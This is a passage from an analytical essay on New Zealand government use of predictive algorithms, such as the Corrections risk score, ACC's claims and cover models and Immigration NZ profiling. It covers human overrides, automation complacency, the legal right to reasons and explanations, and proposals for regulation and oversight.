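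The Court of Appeal has given a good reason for having an override. *Belcher v Chief Executive of the Department of Corrections* (2007) was an appeal against an extended supervision order, which lets the department keep monitoring an offender after release. The evidence for the order included RoC*RoI and two other instruments. The court said that an assessment must allow for events since release, and gave the example of a man left tetraplegic by an accident, who would presumably no longer be a risk whatever his score. Psychologists call this the "broken leg problem", after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema tonight but doesn't take into account that he broke his leg this morning.

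Meehl is better known for showing that simple formulas often predict better than trained experts, and *R v Peta*, another 2007 appeal against a supervision order, lends some support to that finding. The court allowed the appeal partly because someone had made a mistake in working out by hand a score that a computer should have calculated. The score came from the Automated Sexual Recidivism Scale, a separate Corrections instrument, and the court directed that only electronically scored results should go into evidence in future. Together, the two decisions support having a computer calculate the score and people look for facts the computer doesn't have.

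It is less clear whether more discretion makes decisions fairer. Discretion allows prejudice as well as mercy. Gavaghan and colleagues cite a study of police searches in New York in which a statistical model found almost as many weapons as officers did, with far fewer searches and less bias against black and Hispanic people. But Morrison found little evidence that restricting discretion reduces ethnic disparities, and reported that mandatory sentencing in South Australia had affected Aboriginal youth most severely. The team concluded that New Zealand needed its own research on this.

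### When the check is only nominal

An override protects people only if staff are willing to use it. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right, and researchers have studied it for decades in pilots, drivers and others who supervise machines. According to the research Gavaghan and colleagues review, it affects experts as much as novices, training does little to prevent it, and it gets worse as the system improves. The danger is greatest with a tool that is good enough to trust but still makes mistakes a careful person would catch. People tend to check a tool that is obviously bad, and if a tool is far better than any person, it hardly matters whether anyone checks it. The team worried that a tired judge might simply rely on what a risk score "objectively" recommends.

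Even alert staff would miss some errors. When the score predicted twice as many prison terms as followed for some people on community sentences, each score could still have looked reasonable. A probation officer who knew ten people with scores around 0.45 would have expected four or five of them to go to prison within five years. If only two did, that could easily have been luck. Finding an error like this takes data on thousands of people, so a human check on each case can't replace validation.

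Complacency can also make a decision unlawful. When Parliament gives a power to a particular official or board, that official or board must exercise it. They may not hand the decision to someone else without Parliament's authority (improper delegation) or bind themselves in advance to a fixed policy (fettering a discretion). They may take advice, but they must form their own view before approving it. The legal scholar Marion Oswald has applied these rules to algorithms. Officials who unthinkingly follow an in-house score may be fettering their discretion, and if an outside company supplies the tool, they may be improperly delegating the decision.

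The Parole Board can therefore treat the score as one consideration among several, and Johnston says it does. But the written record of a decision may not show whether members thought about the score and agreed with it or deferred to it. The team said an agency could ask for legal authority to delegate decisions to a tool, but only if the tool was clearly better than people at the task. They doubted that any tool would meet that standard where a decision calls for real discretion.

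For these reasons, Gavaghan and colleagues were wary of a simple rule that a human must always be involved. They warned that such guarantees could become "regulatory placebos", which they thought could be worse than having no rule. If an official only rubber-stamps the score, the person affected is no better protected, but the agency can point to the official as proof that the decision was sound, and everyone else has less reason to examine the tool.

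They suggested that officials make their own assessment before looking at the score, then use the score to check their judgement. They also suggested attaching written warnings about a tool's limits, as the Wisconsin court required for COMPAS. They did not know whether either would work, and called for experiments to find out. Records of when staff override the score, and in which direction, would at least show whether the existing safeguard has any effect in practice. In November 2018 someone made an official information request to Corrections about the override, but the department had not published a response when the team finished its report.

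## Checking reasons and challenge: accident compensation and immigration

ACC had been using a model to manage injury claims for about three years before the model attracted much public attention, in September 2017. Lawyers and advocacy groups then demanded details. According to RNZ's *Computer decision-making 'a real risk'* (2017), they feared that ACC was using the model to get people off its books rather than to help them. ACC had published little that could show whether they were right.

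### What the claims model predicts

ACC called the tool a "survival analysis model". Survival analysis estimates the time until an event happens. Medical researchers first used it in drug trials, where the event was a patient's death. For ACC, the event is presumably the end of a claim.

The method can use data from unfinished cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ACC has records of 100 claims for similar back injuries, and 50 end within a month. Ten of the other 50 began only a month before the records stop, so nobody knows how much longer they lasted. Of the remaining 40, 20 end in the second month. Half the claims lasted beyond the first month, and half of those ACC could still follow lasted beyond the second, so an estimated 25 percent of claims last more than two months. Leaving out the ten unfinished claims would give 20 out of 90, or 22 percent, which is too low because all ten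 had already outlasted half of the original group.

ACC's *We're using a predictive modelling tool to better support our clients, faster* lists three predictions: which clients are likely to need help and should get a phone call, which type of case owner should look after them, and how long ACC should expect to manage the claim. ACC built the model from 364,000 past claims. The inputs include the diagnosis, the person's age and type of work, any delay in lodging the claim, earlier injuries, and how incapacitated the person was at the start.

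The Otago team responded in a press release, which Scoop published as *ACC's computer-aided decision-making questioned*. Maclaurin called ACC's description "somewhat vague" and said it left open the possibility that ACC was using the predictions to cut treatment short, or to decline people who looked likely to need a lot of it. He had no evidence that ACC did either. The team set out six questions for agencies. Four of them, on accuracy, explanation, discrimination and staff training, resemble those Knott asked about every government system a year later. The other two were whether the tool distorted the agency's pursuit of its own objectives, and whether staff were "passing the buck" to a machine when they owed people a fair and humane decision. The team wanted ACC to be able to explain how the tool worked in enough detail for a client to appeal against a particular decision.

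The release compared ACC's case owners to drivers who follow Google's navigation and readers who choose a book from Amazon's recommendations. All of them take advice from a machine that draws on far more data than they have, but ACC's decisions can seriously affect someone's life. Shahtahmasebi (2017), in *University of Otago Researchers Criticise ACC for Computer Model Trouble*, credits the comparison to Gavaghan. RNZ credits it to Knott, which is more likely because it directly follows a quotation from him in the release. The comparison omits a difference that matters for appeals. A driver can see the suggested route and ignore it, whereas at ACC the case owner sees the prediction and the injured person is affected by the result.

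Gavaghan himself asked ACC to explain publicly how it used the tool. The team accepted that ACC might already have dealt with these questions internally.

### ACC's reply

In *How we use predictive analytics to improve our clients' experience*, ACC denied targeting clients or sending them back to work before they had recovered, but admitted it should have explained itself better. Case owners had no individual targets for the length of claims, though they worked towards local and regional ones. ACC said it did not use ethnicity or gender. It linked to an external review of the model, which partly provided the public account Gavaghan wanted.

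ACC's two web pages differ on some details, however. According to one, the external review took place in 2013, and ACC checked the model's calibration in 2016 and 2017. According to the other, the review took place in 2014, and ACC updated the model in 2016 and 2017. If ACC changed the model in those years rather than only checking it, the external reviewers examined an older version. The second page also gives two starting dates for the data, April 2007 and April 2009, and does not mention ethnicity or gender.

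The pages also differ on what the model predicts. According to one, it can predict how long someone will take to recover and be fit for work, while the other describes it as predicting how long ACC will manage the claim. A claim can end because the person has recovered or because ACC has stopped paying. If the model was trained on both kinds of claim, a prediction that a claim will be short doesn't necessarily mean a quick recovery, which is close to what the advocacy groups feared. The pages don't make clear whether the training data included both.

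ACC reported that the average time to set up weekly compensation had fallen from 11 days in June 2014 to seven in June 2017, and that client satisfaction had risen from 68 to 78 percent since June 2013. Those are benefits if the model caused them, but neither figure measures how often its predictions were right.

The team had overstated its case on discrimination. The release said there was "simply no way" to remove such bias without making the predictions less accurate. Yet Corrections had already found that it could drop ethnicity from its score without losing accuracy, and Gavaghan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the same was apparently true of "the ACC algorithm". ACC's algorithm still used age, and type of work may be a partial proxy for gender. ACC's only provision for appeals was to invite people with concerns to get in touch.

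### A system that accepts claims but cannot decline them

In July 2018 ACC announced a second system, for the earlier decision about whether an injury qualifies for cover. One of its two logistic regression models uses past decisions to estimate how likely ACC would be to approve a claim, and the other estimates how complex the case will be. Together they either accept the claim or refer it to staff, and only staff can decline it. ACC drew on 12 million claims from 2010 to 2016 and regarded about 90 percent of claims as straightforward. At around two million claims a year, that would leave staff with about 200,000.

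Gavaghan and colleagues approved of this division of work, partly because it avoids the complacency they had warned about. Under the approach they favoured, people and machines have separate tasks, and the machine is reliable enough at its task that nobody needs to monitor it. At ACC the models handle the simple claims on their own, and staff give their full attention to the hard ones.

The case for this depends on how reliable the models are, but the team worked from public descriptions and gave no error rate. The models were also trained on past staff decisions. If staff were too quick to decline some kind of injury between 2010 and 2016, the system will tend to refer similar claims to staff, who may decline them again. Staff also know that any claim they receive is one the models did not accept, and they may count that against it.

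The 2018 stocktake described it as reassuring that most automated decisions were approvals, but the team warned that such tools can still miss people who qualify, as the school-leaver service might. In the cover system, the immediate effect of such a mistake is a delay while staff look at the claim. The claims-management model has no similar staff check. If it wrongly predicts that an injured person will manage alone, nobody phones them, and they may never know that other people got a call.

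ACC's legal position on automating decisions is fairly secure. Bocacao, Knott and Lensen explain in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (2026) that an agency needs explicit legislation to automate a decision that the law gives to a particular person, such as a chief executive. Parliament gave most of ACC's administrative decisions to the corporation itself. ACC might still need new legislation to automate decisions reserved for qualified assessors, such as what rehabilitation support someone needs. Johniel Bocacao, the main author, works at ACC, and Knott had been on the Otago team.

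### Profiling that people don't know about

In April 2018 RNZ reported that Immigration New Zealand was modelling data on people who had overstayed their visas, including their age, gender and ethnicity. The agency wanted to identify those likely to commit crimes or run up hospital bills, so that officials could deport them sooner. It denied accusations of racial profiling.

An overstayer whom officials moved up the list would have received the same deportation notice as anyone else. The person could have challenged the notice, but would have had no reason to ask about a model or to suspect that other people's hospital debts had affected the timing. Similarly, when the software that rates visa applications gives a high rating, the applicant may notice only that the decision is taking a long time. Gavaghan and colleagues also said they knew of no consultation with Pacific peoples about predictive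 tools in immigration, although New Zealand has special legal relationships with the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau.

European law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. New Zealand has no direct equivalent, and the team argued that a right to human involvement would be meaningless to most people unless they also had a right to know that a machine was involved. Parliament was then passing a law that met this condition in one small area, letting officials automate payment arrangements for court fines provided they told people that they could have a person review the result.

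### The right to reasons

Someone who knows about a decision is better placed to learn the reasons for it in New Zealand than in Britain or Australia, where the common law does not oblige officials to give reasons. Under section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982, a person can ask an agency for a written statement of why it made a decision that affects them. The statement must set out the agency's findings on the important facts and refer to the information behind them, and the agency has few grounds for refusing. Section 22 gives access to the internal rules that staff followed. Bocacao and colleagues point out that both sections cover recommendations as well as decisions, so an agency can't avoid them by having an official approve what the model recommends. But the Act gives these rights to people in New Zealand, so they are little help to someone applying for a visa from abroad.

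In *Re Vixen Digital Limited* (2003), the High Court said that reasons must allow anyone with a power of review to understand the thinking behind a decision, and allow people with an interest at stake to understand it well enough to predict what the law allows. The court added that the public had an interest in knowing the standards the board in that case was applying.

*Naidu v Australasian College of Surgeons* (2018) is closer to the problem of a risk score. Dr Naidu had applied for specialist training and asked the college for the personal information it held about him. The college sent a score sheet with coded summaries of a referee's views. He could not tell what the scores were out of or whether some counted more than others. The tribunal held that the college had to supply "the key" to the codes. By the same reasoning, if ACC told a claimant that the model had given a figure of 41,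 it would also have to say whether that meant days or weeks, and what the figure was for.

*Naidu* applied the Privacy Act 1993, which the Privacy Act 2020 has since replaced. Both Acts give people the right to see and correct information that public and private organisations hold about them. According to Bocacao and colleagues, a prediction about a person counts as that person's information under the 2020 Act, so the person can challenge its accuracy.

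Even a person who wins the argument about accuracy may not get a remedy. In a 2010 case under the old Act, the Privacy Commissioner found that a debt collector had breached the duty to check accuracy by passing records to a credit reporter automatically, and that someone had to add a note to the record by hand. But the woman who complained could not show that the breach had harmed her, and Gavaghan and colleagues saw the requirement to show harm as a significant weakness in the Act.

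### What counts as an explanation

Giving reasons is not technically hard for a logistic regression like ACC's, because each input raises or lowers the result by an amount that staff can look up. A neural network has no fixed amount for each input. One remedy is to train a simpler model to imitate the network, at least for cases similar to the one in dispute, and use that model to explain the result.

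Gavaghan and colleagues thought this could be good enough, because the law does not require more of people. Judges give reasons without describing what went on in their brains. A lender may turn someone down largely on a first impression and then sincerely give a different reason. Above all, the person affected needs to know which factors counted and how much. The team argued that a machine should have to meet that standard, but not a higher one.

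The comparison is fair up to a point, but the fact that people often misreport their own reasons hardly justifies accepting inaccurate explanations of a model, especially one that an agency will apply to thousands of cases. The second model may also misidentify the factors behind the first model's result. It might give a claimant's age as the deciding factor when the first model had relied mainly on the diagnosis, and the claimant would then appeal on the wrong point.

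Bocacao and colleagues read section 23 more strictly. They say an approximate or after-the-fact explanation is not enough, and that an agency breaches the Act if it uses AI that cannot faithfully explain a decision with a personal impact. That would seem to rule out many of the explanation tools welcomed in the 2019 report, though Knott co-wrote both documents. If they are right, an agency making decisions about individuals has a strong legal reason to prefer a simple model, even if a complex one is somewhat more accurate.

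Secrecy can prevent an explanation even when the model is simple. The team therefore wanted agencies to build their own tools or buy from companies that would let them publish the details, as ACC had done.

### Why the team wanted a regulator

Gavaghan and colleagues did not think people could be left to police these tools themselves, even with good rights to be given reasons for decisions. Most people lack the time, money or expertise. Those who do complain will naturally ask what happened to them and their families, not whether the model is biased against a group. Courts can't easily solve this either, because a small country produces few test cases and each ruling is tied to the facts of its case.

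The team proposed an independent regulator to work alongside the agencies' own checks. An agency that wanted a new tool, or a new use for an old one, would first assess it with a questionnaire like the PHRaE and send the regulator a report. The regulator could accept the report, ask for more information, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission. It would keep a register of the tools in use and publish an annual report listing each model's inputs and outputs, unless that would help people to game the model. Agencies would reassess their tools and report back every one to three years. The team compared this with how New Zealand regulates medicines, which need approval before sale and can be withdrawn if they later prove unsafe.

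The legal scholar Chris Reed had objected to AI regulators in general, arguing that nobody can regulate well until the risks are known. The team answered that this might be true of AI as a whole, but the main risks of government prediction were already familiar, and a regulator did not need a complete list of them to start work. The reply is convincing for a score as old as RoC*RoI.

A harder objection was that a new regulator would overlap with existing ones. New Zealand already had a Privacy Commissioner and a Human Rights Commission, and a House of Lords committee had concluded that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. The team replied that agencies would have to consult several bodies about each tool, and that none of those bodies had the staff or technical skill to test a model for accuracy and bias. This reply shows a need for more money and statisticians,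 but not for a new organisation. The team more or less conceded the point, saying that the government could give the job to an existing body.

### What came instead

The government chose a voluntary commitment, the Algorithm Charter, launched in 2020. Agencies that sign it promise to be open about their algorithms, involve the people affected, reflect Māori perspectives and keep human oversight. Bocacao and colleagues compare it with a Canadian directive that is narrower but more exact. Both provide for explanations of decisions, but only the directive specifies what an adequate explanation contains. Canada also requires agencies to publish their impact assessments.

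The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter's first year and found public reporting "fragmented and incomplete". It suggested that the government consider an oversight body and a register updated every year. Bocacao and colleagues sorted the review's suggestions into seven groups and judged that the government had completed only two of them. In December 2023 officials issued a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's impact, but by March 2026 no agency had published a completed assessment. The government has appointed an expert AI panel, which has no oversight powers, and has promised a central AI register by 2027. Its separate guidance on generative AI overlaps with the Charter.

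When officials surveyed agencies about their use of AI in 2024, ACC did not report the tools it had declared in 2018. Bocacao and colleagues attribute this to officials asking for "AI use cases" without asking about particular techniques. Gavaghan's team had foreseen much the same problem in 2019, when it avoided "AI" as a category.

Bocacao and colleagues argue that the laws on official information, privacy and public records are already adequate for government systems, and that the problem is the confusing mix of guidance beneath them. They propose a single New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual, modelled on the government's information security manual. It would require some safeguards and recommend others, and an agency that skipped a recommended safeguard would have to record that it accepted the risk. They also want agencies to post their assessments on data.govt.nz straight away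 and say who last reviewed each tool and when. An agency that posted nothing would look badly run, and they hope this would push it to improve.

A public list would have told ACC's claimants about the 2014 model years earlier, and it would cost little. But agencies have been free to publish impact assessments since 2023 and none has done so, which suggests that embarrassment is a weak incentive. The manual would include a process for accrediting systems. How much outside scrutiny that brings will depend on who runs the process and whether they can refuse accreditation. Section 23 still works only when someone knows enough to ask.
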